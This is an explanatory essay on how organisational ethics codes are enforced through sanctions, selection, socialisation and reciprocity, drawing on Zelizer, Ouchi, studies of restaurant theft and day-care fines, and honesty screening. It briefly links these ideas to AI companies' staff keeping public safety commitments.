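# How organisational ethics codes are enforced: sanctions, selection, socialisation and reciprocity

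## What an ethics code is and the four ways it can be enforced

An ethics code is a written set of rules for how a defined group of people, such as a company's staff or a profession's members, should behave. Most large companies have one. In 1999 Gary Weaver, Linda Klebe Treviño and Philip Cochran reported on a survey of 1,000 major US corporations in which 78 percent cited a code of ethics, 51 percent had a telephone line for reporting concerns and 30 percent had an office for ethics and legal compliance. An organisation with a code still has to get people to follow it. In *Ethics in the Economy*, the sociologist Viviana Zelizer (2007) described four ways this happens: the organisation rewards and punishes conduct, it chooses whom to employ, colleagues teach newcomers what conduct is expected, and people follow the rules because of what they owe their colleagues. AI companies now face the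 same problem, because they depend on their staff to carry out the promises they publish about limiting the risks of their systems.

### The parts of a code

In December 2003, during a Pentagon contracting scandal, Boeing brought its former president Harry Stonecipher out of retirement to run the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Dismisses CEO Over Affair*, he helped to draft a code of conduct and required all 159,000 employees to attend a half-day ethics session and sign a pledge to follow the code. An employee later wrote to the chairman, Lewis Platt, and several others about correspondence between Stonecipher and a female executive. CBS News reported that the tip was anonymous and also went to the company's legal and ethics leaders. Investigators interviewed the pair, who acknowledged a consensual affair, and the board demanded Stonecipher's resignation fifteen months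 after he had taken over. Zelizer quotes him as later saying, "I violated my own standards."

Zelizer takes her account of a code's parts from another sociologist, Charles Tilly. A code has categories (the people, activities and places it covers), a procedure for identifying a breach, and a rule that separates what people must do from what they must not. Some codes also fix a penalty. In a code on office romance, these parts settle whether an affair away from the premises counts, who has to report one and to whom, whether repeated flirting is already a breach, and whether a breach means automatic dismissal. Changing one part can alter the code a good deal. In 1989 Wal-Mart forbade married employees to date any other employee, even after a separation. By 2005 it had narrowed the category to couples in which one partner could influence the other's terms of employment.

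People mostly judge everyday wrongdoing by degree, whereas a code sets a fixed rule, and the penalty for breaking it need not match the damage. Zelizer retells a story from Ralph Larsen, a former chief executive of Johnson & Johnson. As a young executive in the early 1960s, Larsen made an ordering error that cost the company $25,000. His boss asked whether he had learned anything, and Larsen kept his job. At about the same time, the company immediately fired another employee for taking two bottles of baby shampoo from the plant.

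The rule that Stonecipher broke was much vaguer. Boeing said that the relationship violated its code of conduct, although the woman did not report directly to him and the affair had no effect on the company's business (CNN Money, 2005). Platt told reporters that the affair itself was not a violation, but that the circumstances around it showed poor judgement. The code's wording allows both accounts. It required employees to avoid conduct that might raise questions about the company's honesty, impartiality or reputation "or otherwise cause embarrassment to the company". The rule was so broad that the board had to decide for itself what counted as a breach.

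### Display and enforcement

A code can have two effects for an organisation. Its display effect is on the organisation's image, as it advertises vigilance and uprightness, or membership of an elite, to people inside and outside. Its enforcement effect is its direct influence on conduct inside the organisation. In Zelizer's view, enacting a code nearly always involves some display, and many a code impresses the naive but "leaves knowledgeable insiders smirking".

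An organisation can display an ethics code without enforcing it, because display only requires that the right people know the code exists. To enforce it, somebody inside has to do something that may hurt, such as turning down an applicant with excellent sales figures or dismissing a chief executive whom the stock market likes. In *Organizations, Competition, and Ethics*, her reply to Zelizer, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that merely having a code is an advantage. She says the appearance of self-regulation deflects the attention of outside authorities, and members learn to trust that the organisation will handle any sanction in its own interest.

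Vaughan also points out that punishing an individual is easier than changing an organisation and quickly gives the public the impression that the problem is solved. That makes a dismissal hard to classify from outside. Stonecipher's dismissal was a real penalty for the company's most senior employee, but it was also a signal from a contractor that needed the Pentagon's goodwill. The press reports contain only anecdotal evidence of how far it changed the conduct of everyone else at Boeing. One employee, speaking anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, asked what the day of recommitment to ethics had been for.

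Zelizer expects the balance between display and enforcement to depend on why an organisation wrote its code. Where a regulator pushed for it, staff may comply for show, satisfying the regulator without stopping the abuse. Where the organisation copied a prestigious rival, she expects even more attention to labels and procedures, and less to whether anything changed. A code prompted by an internal crisis is more likely to bring wide monitoring and seriously affect conduct. These are predictions, and real cases tend to mix the motives. According to Paul Starr's history of the profession, the American Medical Association adopted its code in response to New York State's repeal of its medical licensing statutes in 1844. The code barred doctors from stealing one another's patients, advising affluent friends free of charge and disagreeing publicly about a patient's treatment. These rules governed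 conduct and also helped defend a threatened monopoly.

Lynn Paine, who has researched the content of ethics codes, is more sceptical about whether they are worth studying. In *Putting Codes in Perspective* (2007), she finds that a formal code often has little to do with how a company responds to an ethical question, though it can be a useful guide and reference point.

### Four routes, one cashier

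Zelizer attributes a code's influence on conduct, where it has any, to four clusters of causes. A cashier can illustrate all four, although Zelizer uses this example only for sanctions and selection.

Suppose the cashier is tempted to take twenty dollars from the till. Sanctions, the rewards and penalties attached to keeping or breaking the code, are the most obvious thing that might stop her. If the organisation has just made a show of firing another cashier for theft, everyone who handles its money has been warned. Such a firing is a formal penalty, meaning that the written rules provide for it and an authority imposes it. Sanctions also include rewards for good conduct, such as a bonus for a year in which the till always balanced. Simply removing offenders counts too, and it does some good even if nobody hears about it, because the thief no longer has access to the money. Zelizer adds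 the condition that somebody must actually deliver the rewards and penalties.

Selection starts before the cashier handles any money. The employer turns away candidates who lack credentials, a record of reliability, or attributes that employers associate with honesty. Zelizer remarks that cashiers generally go through much more screening for moral responsibility than computer programmers do. Employers can be wrong about which attributes go with honesty, and a screen based on the wrong ones only shrinks the pool of applicants. Selection in the full sense also includes who applies in the first place and who chooses to stay or leave. Dismissal is therefore both a sanction and a form of selection, since it warns the remaining cashiers and changes the makeup of the group.

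Once the cashier has the job, she learns from her colleagues what is done and not done, a process called socialisation. She sees experienced colleagues count the drawer twice and call a witness when it comes up short. She jokes about borrowing a twenty until payday and nobody laughs. Zelizer's example is an organisation where everyone shows horror, or fright, at the idea of falsifying accounts. A new member becomes more reluctant to cheat there, almost regardless of how likely detection and punishment are. Zelizer gives this daily teaching by fellow workers far more credit than the pious exhortations of chief executives, which Stonecipher's half-day sessions more closely resembled.

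Reciprocity is the subtlest of the four. The cashier keeps the rules partly because her colleagues do and because they depend on one another. If two cashiers share a drawer, a shortage casts suspicion on both, so each one's honesty protects the other. It also gives the other some reason to expect fair treatment later. Zelizer's example is a team of software developers who come to owe it to each other to protect the software's secrets from outside competitors.

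Socialisation and reciprocity are easy to confuse because both work through colleagues, but they differ in what remains when the colleagues change. If the cashier moves to a branch where she knows nobody, she keeps the habits she has learned, but her obligations to the woman who shared her old drawer do not carry over. She and her new colleagues have yet to build up similar obligations to each other.

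### How each route can be turned against the code

Zelizer notes that all four methods of enforcement are vulnerable to collusion. Sanctions become less effective when violators help each other hide violations from those who could punish them. For example, two cashiers might sign off each other's false refunds so that the books balance. Rule-breakers can use selection to recruit accomplices, as when a supervisor who skims the till hires a friend who will keep quiet. Through socialisation, a cashier can learn theft as readily as honesty if her colleagues treat a little skimming as part of the pay. Reciprocity can lead violators to protect one another once each knows enough about the others to ruin them.

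Michel Anteby observed something similar in a French aerospace factory, in a study that Zelizer summarises. Workers used company machines and materials, on company time, to make parts for their own vehicles, barbecues and household appliances. The plant's code strictly forbade this. The practice depended on extensive cooperation, and bosses who learned of it often had little choice but to tolerate it. The workers who were punished had typically operated outside the arrangement or fallen out with others in it, so the code's penalty mostly served to make workers comply with the arrangement.

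Vaughan adds a case she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which socialisation teaches people the wrong rule. People inside an organisation come to see an act as ordinary business, even though outsiders would call it unethical or illegal. They have no need to conceal a breach or excuse it to themselves, because they do not perceive one.

Zelizer argues that weak enforcement makes a breach possible but does not supply the motive. She looks for the motive in individual advantage, loyalty between people, and unauthorised group enterprises like the one in Anteby's factory. Loyalty complicates her scheme because the bond that gives the cashier a reason not to steal also gives her a reason not to report a colleague who does.

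### Where the list comes from, and two others like it

Zelizer compiled the list of four ways to enforce an ethics code from existing studies. She called her paper a preliminary survey and did not test the scheme. She also ranked the four by cost and by how deeply they change an organisation, a ranking she calls "risky". Other scholars have classified enforcement differently.

In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, the management scholar William Ouchi (1980) argued that the way an organisation controls its members depends on how easily it can measure each member's contribution and how far members share its goals. If measurement is easy, a market is enough. The organisation pays for each contribution at its price, so it hardly matters that people's goals diverge. If measurement is harder and goals diverge somewhat, the organisation needs a bureaucracy, with rules and superiors who check on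 subordinates. A bureaucracy needs legitimacy, which is the employees' belief that those who make and apply the rules are entitled to do so. If measurement is almost impossible, the organisation has to rely on a clan, a group whose members have absorbed common values so completely that nobody has to audit them.

Sanctions in Zelizer's sense belong mostly with Ouchi's markets and bureaucracies, and socialisation belongs with his clans. Ouchi's scheme adds a reason why an organisation would rely on one route more than another. A till is easy to check by comparing the money in the drawer with the receipts. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, took a corporate research laboratory as the opposite case. No manager can write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take ten or even fifty years to become clear, so there is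 little basis for penalties. The laboratory therefore recruits a select few whose schooling has already taught them the desired values, and it maintains ceremonies such as seminars and the writing of journal articles. Ouchi expected every real organisation to mix the three modes.

The two schemes use the word "reciprocity" differently. For Ouchi, it is a norm of fair exchange, such as a day's work for a day's pay, that underlies markets, bureaucracies and clans. Zelizer's reciprocity is narrower and holds between colleagues.

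In his chapter *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), the philosopher Philip Pettit asked which principles for designing public institutions follow from rational choice theory, an approach to explaining conduct that social scientists took from economics. Jordi Tena-Sánchez (2011) summarises his answer in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*. Designers should write rules for ordinary people who are reasonably willing to comply, and should try screens before sanctions. Lawyers use a screen when they reject a juror with an interest in the case. They need not claim that the juror would misbehave, and the court does not need strict monitoring and penalties to keep him honest. Pettit uses sanctions second, in a form that does not insult people who are willing to comply, and reserves harsh ones for people who repeatedly behave as knaves.

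Zelizer calls screening people "selection". Pettit's screens can also apply to options, which Zelizer's list does not cover. For example, a till that opens only when a sale goes through gives the cashier fewer chances to steal, but the employer learns nothing from it about her character.

### Rules for staff and commitments by the company

The codes in Zelizer's paper are rules that an organisation sets for its own people. Google's 2004 code is typical. It covered harassment, drugs, conflicts of interest and confidential information, banned cats from company premises, and ended with a warning of discipline up to dismissal. Vaughan observes that codes like these target fairly minor offences by individuals who put their own interests ahead of the organisation's. They omit collective action that people take to achieve the organisation's goals, which she considers much more harmful to society.

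Boeing had both kinds of trouble. Stonecipher's affair did not benefit the company, which punished him for it. In an earlier case, prosecutors accused two former mid-level managers of stealing documents from a rival, Lockheed Martin, during the bidding for a rocket contract. The alleged theft could have benefited Boeing, and the Air Force responded by suspending Boeing itself from competing for such contracts.

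An organisation can also bind itself by making commitments to outsiders, such as customers, regulators or the public. The people who decide to break those commitments may also control hiring, promotion and dismissal. In a case Zelizer retells from the sociologist Robert Jackall, an accountant at a large American firm found that its top officers were bribing foreign officials and fudging internal accounts, including pension funds. He complained, and the company demoted and transferred him. When an influential friend inside the firm took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee, the company immediately fired the friend and had armed guards escort him from the building.

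An AI company's safety commitment, a public statement of what it will or will not do to limit the risks of its systems, is a commitment to outsiders in this sense. But the company relies on its staff to keep it. If it has promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, some employees have to run the tests, others have to report the results accurately, and someone has to be willing to delay the release. Sanctions, selection, socialisation and reciprocity all act on those employees, much as they act on the cashier. Unlike a cashier who takes money from the till, however, an engineer who cuts a safety test short may be doing what her manager asked.

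## Sanctions and when they deter

### From the rule to the penalty

An employer who wants to deter cashiers from stealing needs more than a written penalty. The rule has to make clear what counts as theft. Someone has to notice that money is missing and report it to a person with authority, who has to establish who took it and impose the penalty. If any of these steps fails, the thief can go unpunished. The other cashiers also have to hear about the penalty to learn from it.

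Exceptions can quickly make a clear rule on gifts unclear. Zelizer quotes the 2003 ethics code of the retailer Toys "R" Us, which generally prohibited employees from accepting gifts from suppliers or customers. It made exceptions for perishable items with little resale value, other non-cash gifts worth less than $50 if they were not regular or frequent, and gifts that an ombudsperson approved as serving a legitimate business purpose. A buyer who accepted three $40 pens from one supplier in a year could argue that the gifts were not frequent.

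Misconduct is easiest to detect when it leaves a record, as theft from a till does. But the record may not show who took the money. An employer who cannot tell which of two cashiers took money from a shared drawer must either drop the matter or risk punishing an innocent person.

Loyalty often keeps employees from reporting their colleagues. Zelizer retells a case that the sociologist Calvin Morrill found at a major toy company. On a business trip to Southeast Asia, two prominent officials accepted Rolex watches for themselves and jade jewellery for their wives because they believed the gifts strengthened the company's ties to a supplier. Their senior vice president objected vigorously and ordered them to return everything. But he also recognised their dilemma, so the three agreed that he would travel to Asia to talk to the suppliers and that the two men would accept no more gifts until then.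 Nobody told the company's ethics committee. Employees who do report colleagues are regularly accused of disloyalty and self-promotion.

Most codes that Zelizer examined end with the threat of dismissal, though employers may also withdraw privileges, demote the offender or hand the case to prosecutors. A manager who dismisses someone has to find and train a replacement, and may have to defend the decision in court. It is easier to let the offender resign "for personal reasons", but the remaining staff then hear only that a colleague has left.

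### The deterrence condition

As Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) note in *A Fine is a Price*, the theory that punishment deters crime goes back at least to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. The economist Gary Becker gave it new strength in 1968. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach when

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose an employee could gain 10,000 by steering a contract to a friend, and that dismissal would cost her 50,000 in lost earnings. If the chance of dismissal is 10 percent, the expected penalty is 5,000, which is half of what she would gain, so it does not deter her. At 20 percent, the expected penalty equals the gain, and above that she would expect to lose money by steering the contract.

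The chance of punishment can be as low as 10 percent even when the rate at each step looks tolerable. Suppose someone notices half of all such breaches, people report half of those, investigators can prove 80 percent of the reported cases, and managers punish half of the proven ones. Multiplying these shares gives 10 percent. If the employer bought a perfect detection system, the chance of punishment would rise only to 20 percent, which is the break-even point. The employer would also have to get more people to report or more managers to act.

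The employer could instead leave the probability at 10 percent and raise the penalty above 100,000. In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the probability. A higher penalty also looks cheaper, since monitoring costs money and a harsher clause costs almost nothing to write. Becker therefore described little monitoring combined with heavy punishment as an efficient strategy. But Dickens and colleagues observed in 1989 that firms seldom use it, and *Cleaning House*, a study of restaurant theft by Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), repeats the observation.

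One likely reason is that an employer cannot do much worse to an employee than dismiss her, and dismissal does her little harm if another employer soon hires her. Managers may also be more reluctant to impose a heavier penalty. If the penalty in the example doubles to 100,000 and managers react by punishing a quarter of the proven cases instead of half, the chance of punishment falls to 5 percent and the expected penalty stays at 5,000.

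Psychological research gives a further reason to prefer certainty. According to Gneezy and Rustichini's summary, it finds that punishment reduces a behaviour most effectively when it is certain and immediate. People also tend to get used to a punishment that stays the same, so its effect weakens over time. The formula leaves out both delay and habituation, so it gives a dismissal two years after the event the same weight as one on the same day.

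The formula also makes three assumptions about the employee. The first is that she knows the real chance of punishment. In practice she acts on her own estimate, so it matters whether she has heard of earlier cases. The second is that she keeps the 10,000 even if the company catches her. If she had to pay it back on top of the penalty, a chance of about 17 percent would be enough to deter her. The third is that she has no scruples. Pierce and colleagues drop this assumption in their own model, where theft has a moral cost even if nobody is watching. If the breach would trouble the employee as much as losing 6,000, a 10 percent chance of punishment would deter her, because the expected penalty of 5,000 and the moral cost of 6,000 together exceed the gain.

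Employers also partly control the gain from misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment in which more than 80 call-centre workers made more than 6,500 calls to donors, under either a fixed wage or pay based on their performance relative to other workers. Relative pay raised productivity, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. An employer who pays people to outperform their colleagues raises the gain from cheating, and so needs more monitoring or heavier penalties to keep misconduct from increasing.

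Rewards for good conduct strengthen deterrence, because an offender loses the bonus as well as facing the penalty. The Institute of Business Ethics (IBE), which advises companies on their ethics programmes, recommends keeping such rewards proportionate and easy to understand, and warns that they can divide staff if they seem unfair.

### Two field studies of monitoring

Economists call an employee who follows the deterrence condition a "rational cheater", meaning that she cheats whenever she expects a net benefit. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues looked for rational cheaters among call-centre staff. They experimentally varied how closely the employer appeared to monitor its callers and observed how this affected the fabrication of donation reports. Because the researchers controlled the variation, they did not have to worry that the employer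 was watching its worst callers more closely.

A significant fraction of the employees, but not all of them, cheated more when monitoring was weaker, as the model predicts. An employer who designs all its controls for rational cheaters therefore misjudges some of its staff. The experiment also concerns a lie that an audit can expose, since the supposed donor either pledged money or did not. It provides less guidance about breaches that depend on judgement, such as a slightly flattering report to a manager.

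Pierce and colleagues studied a much larger group over a longer period. Their data cover 392 restaurants from five chains, in 38 American states, between March 2010 and February 2012. All the restaurants adopted Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for signs of theft by servers. In the most common scam, the "wagon wheel", a customer pays for a drink and leaves. The server uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, reprints the first bill without it, and pockets the difference. Servers also cancelled sales, or recorded meals as free, after customers had paid.

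The program sent each restaurant manager a weekly report naming the servers it flagged for suspected theft. The vendor also ran it on records from before its introduction, so the researchers could see earlier thefts that the managers had not seen. Restaurants received the program at different times, depending on the vendor's installation schedule. This let Pierce and colleagues compare the change at a restaurant that had just adopted it with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for it.

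Identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 percent. The effect grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although the data for the third month cover fewer restaurants. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, around 7 percent, including $927 from high-margin drinks. The rise in revenue is over a hundred times the fall in identifiable theft. Servers who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips, or the program may have stopped a great deal of theft that it could not identify, and the sales figures are compatible with either explanation.

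A few managers told the researchers that they had fired the servers named in the reports, but most were reluctant to do so, because training new servers takes time and money and they would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Some also feared that an accusation would cause resentment. Managers had often been servers themselves and knew the tricks. So most of them mentioned the program in casual conversation and let word spread, or announced it to everyone before anything happened.

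Theft fell anyway, and mostly among servers who stayed. When Pierce and colleagues compared the same people before and after, hourly theft dropped by about as much as it did across the restaurants as a whole, so staff turnover explains little of the decline. Servers with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave, but rarely within two weeks of a report to the manager, so they had probably quit voluntarily. Servers probably changed their conduct because they now expected someone to notice theft. This is only weak evidence that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty, because the study did not vary the penalty and the servers may well have believed that their managers would start firing people.

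The study's main weakness is that the program flags only large and flagrant cases of theft, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant, because its designers wanted to avoid false accusations. The installation dates were also not assigned at random, but they were only weakly related to earlier theft or revenue. When the researchers shuffled the dates among restaurants 60 times, the false dates produced much smaller effects. The 2013 draft, which contains these figures, concluded that misconduct is "primarily a result of managerial policies". In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) wrote more cautiously that it is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics and that policies can influence it too.

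### Penalties that backfire

Gneezy and Rustichini found a case in which a penalty increased the behaviour it was meant to deter. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. These centres cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

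Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week. The average was about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine and almost 19 in the four weeks after its removal. The four centres without a fine showed no noticeable change. A teacher always knew which parents were late, so detection was certain, but the fine still failed to deter them.

The popular explanation, taken from the paper's title, is that the fine put a price on lateness, so parents no longer saw it as an imposition on the teacher and simply bought the extra time. At 10 shekels it was cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned about the centre. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents did not know how the centre would respond if they came late too often, and it might have excluded their child. From the fine, they inferred that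 the worst that could happen was losing 10 shekels. They tested this over three or four weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often. Their earlier uncertainty did not return when the fine was cancelled.

The two explanations have different implications for an ethics code. If the fine acted as a price, an employer should avoid penalties that look like payment for permission. If it acted as information, the mistake was to reveal that the maximum penalty was low, and an employer could avoid this by reserving the right to impose a harsher one. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works like this one, and they assume that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. The parents were also customers of the centres, whereas an employee who keeps breaking a rule could lose their job.

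Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) ran the experiment again in ten centres over 18 weeks, with the same fine, and described it in an unpublished note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. They adopted suggestions from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, and the managers agreed to let him call them about the study. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for individual families, and the increase was largest among those who had already been late most often.

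Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. They gave people recruited online a written version of the day-care situation and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people anticipated, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that the price explanation predicts. But the respondents were only predicting their behaviour. They could not test the centre's reaction over several weeks, which is how Gneezy and Rustichini think the real parents learned to be late.

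The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine provides a counterexample with real parents. In January 2013 it began to fine parents who collected their children late from any of its 32 municipal leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from a monthly average of about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They attribute the difference from Haifa to the design of the penalty. Parents sat on the working group that prepared it. The town justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and hardly mentioned its own costs, which were only about 9,000 euros a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

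Any of these features might have made the difference. The possibility of exclusion fits the information explanation, since parents in Asnières knew that a worse penalty could follow. The appeal to the staff's trouble fits the price explanation, because it reminded parents of the moral reason for punctuality. Deschamps and Pénin compare one year with the next in a single town that made all its changes at once, so their figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They add that parents are punctual partly because they believe other parents are, and that a visible penalty can protect this belief when some families openly ignore the rule.

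Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) examined the change of attitude more directly in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. They ran three studies of dilemmas in which each person does better by not cooperating but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of surveillance and sanctions than under none. The second study also indicated that this was because sanctions prompted people to see the choice as a business decision, whereas without sanctions they were more inclined to see it as an ethical one.

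The deterrence condition can accommodate this result if it includes moral aversion to a breach. An employee who would feel a breach as badly as a loss of 12,000 passes up a gain of 10,000 even without a penalty. Suppose her employer then introduces a penalty of 20,000 with a 10 percent chance of punishment, which is an expected penalty of 2,000. If she also starts to treat the matter as a business calculation and loses her moral aversion, the expected penalty is too small to deter her, and she takes the 10,000. An expected penalty above 10,000 would still deter her.

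Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants faced dilemmas devised by the researchers rather than decisions under their own employer's code. Their result and the one from Haifa both concern weak sanctions, and neither shows that a substantial penalty would encourage serious breaches. The danger of encouraging breaches is greatest when staff keep a rule mostly out of conscience and their employer attaches a token penalty to it, perhaps to show outsiders that the rule is enforced.

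### Displacement into grey areas

A penalty that stops the conduct it targets may shift misconduct elsewhere. Zelizer expects a code with a sharp boundary to concentrate monitoring and compliance along that boundary and to push doubtful conduct into areas the code leaves grey. People who handle money would become scrupulous about the transactions the code covers but stay willing to compromise on others. For example, a cashier who knows that her employer audits the cash may count it to the last cent but still give her friends the staff discount.

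Zelizer offered this as a hypothesis and had no data to test it, but it follows from the deterrence condition if an employer's capacity for monitoring is limited. When auditors spend more time on cash, they have less for discounts, so punishment becomes more likely for cash breaches and less likely for discount breaches.

Pierce and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether monitoring displaces misconduct. They read studies by Olken in 2007 and Yang in 2008 as suggesting that when monitoring curbs one corrupt activity, others may grow to replace the lost income. However, Duflo and colleagues found no such shift among teachers whose attendance was monitored, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that a sudden change in policing did not move crime to other neighbourhoods. Displacement therefore seems to depend on what alternatives the person has.

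The restaurant servers' basic wage was at or below the legal minimum and they lived largely on tips, so a server who stole less could earn back some of the lost income by selling more drinks and looking after customers. The rise in sales suggests that many did. An employee on a flat salary does not have this option. The study also does not rule out that servers switched to other kinds of theft, because the program covered only six kinds, and a server could still have eaten the restaurant's food or taken its stock home.

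Groups have more room to adapt than individuals do. Zelizer expects people in an unauthorised joint enterprise, such as the aerospace workers who made barbecue parts on company machines, to change what is visible just enough to appear to comply while they carry on.

An employer can try to close the gaps with a broad rule, as Boeing did when it forbade any conduct that might embarrass the company. A rule like that covers almost all conduct, but employees cannot tell in advance what it prohibits.

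### Offenders at the top

Jack Welch, the former chief executive of General Electric, argued for public dismissal in his 2005 bestseller *Winning*. In a passage Zelizer quotes, he wrote that a company with a culture of integrity never passes off a rule-breaker's departure as a private decision. He wanted offenders "hanged—publicly", so that everyone learns why they had to go. Lawyers may advise the company to say less, but Welch thought a manager who has the facts right should be comfortable explaining who broke which rule and how.

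His argument addresses the gap between punishing an offender and making sure that others know. A dismissal that nobody hears about does not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Publicity may also weaken the protection that colleagues give one another, since Zelizer expects loyalty to resist a code stubbornly but to be vulnerable to public disclosure. Still, Welch's claim of "enormous organizational benefits" is a manager's judgement. The restaurants cut theft with few dismissals and hardly any confrontation. However, their managers were dealing with small thefts by many people, and a single large fraud may call for a different response.

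Welch also assumes that a company's leaders want its rules kept. In the case of Jackall's accountant, whom Zelizer calls Brady, the top officers broke the rules themselves by falsifying the accounts for their own financial gain. The rules were clear enough, and Brady, a British-trained chartered accountant, could recognise a breach. He reported it, and the company demoted him. A friend then took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee and lost his job.

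The first steps towards a penalty had therefore worked, but no penalty followed because the officers whom Brady accused had more power in the company than he did. Stonecipher was as senior at Boeing as those officers were in Brady's company, but the tip about him reached the chairman and several others, and the board was willing to act against him. Zelizer concludes from Brady's case that enforcement works only within limits set by a company's power structure. She also expects people to use codes as weapons in internal power struggles.

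Brady's company carried out the kind of conspicuous dismissal Welch recommends, with armed guards escorting the friend from the building. Any employee who watched could see that reporting an officer brought a severe, immediate penalty and no gain, and so had reason not to report one.

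## Selection of people likely to keep the code

The managers who installed Restaurant Guard kept most of their servers and got them to steal less. An employer can also try to hire people who would not steal. Zelizer expects managers to find this easier than using sanctions, socialisation or reciprocity. But hiring is only one stage of selection, which also covers who applies, who leaves, and who then finds a similar job with another employer.

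### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction–selection–attrition model. In this model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire those who seem to fit, and people who turn out to fit badly leave. As this repeats, the staff become more alike, and their shared characteristics come to define the organisation. Schneider proposed that founders and top managers have a lasting influence because the people they choose attract and choose others.

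If he is right, two branches of the same retailer could have the same ethics code and still come to employ staff who differ in honesty. If the supervisor at one branch ignores missing cash, a cashier who wants to skim has a reason to apply there, and an honest cashier tired of covering for colleagues has a reason to leave. At a strict branch, a cashier who skims feels uncomfortable and looks for another job.

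The evidence for the model is uneven. Support for the influence of founders is mostly indirect, and a direct test gave only weak support for the claim that attraction helps to make each organisation distinctive. In *Do People Make the Place*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave participants job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. The people who chose each organisation differed in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs the researchers measured.

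### Honest and dishonest applicants

Honesty is harder to measure than a need for achievement, because dishonest people have a reason to hide their dishonesty. Economists therefore use games in which players can earn more by cheating and nobody can prove that a particular player did.

In one such game, which researchers gave to students in Denmark, a player guesses how a die will land and wins if the guess is correct. Only the player knows the guess, so the player can misreport it. Over 60 rolls, an honest player should guess correctly about 10 times. A player who claims 35 correct guesses has probably lied about 25 of the 50 wrong ones, a cheating rate of one half. Luck makes this estimate imprecise for one person but matters less across a large group.

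Between 14 and 17 percent of the Danish students barely cheated, and 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time they could. Honest students were more likely to want a career in public service.

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to prefer a public-sector job, while those who showed more concern for others were less likely to. Cheating on the same task also predicted corrupt behaviour among working civil servants, so the task is probably relevant to conduct on the job.

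The difference probably arises because a government job offers a dishonest person more in India than in Denmark. Where officials can take bribes at little risk, a government post brings income on top of the salary, and someone willing to take bribes values it more than an honest person does. Denmark has little public corruption, so a person who mainly wants money can usually do better in a private firm. That leaves the public service with more applicants who want the work for other reasons. The two studies cannot prove this explanation, because India and Denmark also differ in how secure, prestigious and well paid their government jobs are.

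If the explanation is right, sanctions also influence who applies. An agency known for punishing bribery is less attractive to dishonest applicants, so its penalties can improve its staff before it punishes any of them. Higher pay is less certain to help. It may attract good candidates who could not otherwise afford the job, but it also makes the job more attractive to people who care mostly about money.

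An employer cannot rely on ordinary entrance standards to make up for a pool of applicants prone to corruption. Hanna and Wang found that choosing the applicants with the highest ability would not change the pool's average propensity for corruption, so they suggest screening for characteristics other than ability. They warn, however, that explicit measures of honesty may predict little. In their study, students' cheating predicted which jobs they wanted, but their stated attitudes to corruption did not do so systematically.

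### The arithmetic of an imperfect screen

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs as cashiers and 100 of them, or 10 percent, would break the rule against taking money from the till. The employer screens out 60 percent of these people and 20 percent of everyone else, which removes 60 of the 100 potential thieves and 180 of the 900 honest applicants. That leaves 760 people, of whom 40 would steal. If the employer hires all 760, or picks among them at random, about 5.3 percent of the new cashiers would break the rule.

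The screen has nearly halved the problem, which is useful, but the employer still needs to check the tills.

Now suppose that potential thieves learn which answers the screen rewards, so that it rejects only 30 percent of them, while honest applicants do not prepare. Then 70 potential thieves and 720 honest people pass, and about 8.9 percent of the new cashiers would steal. Coaching has removed roughly three quarters of the improvement, and the employer still turns away the same 180 honest applicants. The employer may not notice the change, since the share of applicants who pass rises only from 76 to 79 percent.

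The screen's benefit depends on the gap between the two rejection rates. If coaching lowered the rate for potential thieves to 20 percent, they would pass as often as honest people, and the share of thieves among new cashiers would be back at 10 percent. If coaching lowered the rate further, the screen would be worse than choosing at random. At a rejection rate of 10 percent, for example, 90 thieves and 720 honest applicants would pass, so 11.1 percent of the new cashiers would steal.

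Adding a second screen helps if it catches people for different reasons than the first. If it had the original rejection rates and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 16 of the 592 applicants who passed both would be thieves, or 2.7 percent. But the errors of two honesty questionnaires are likely to be related, because an applicant who has learned to pass one can probably pass the other.

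### What integrity tests predict

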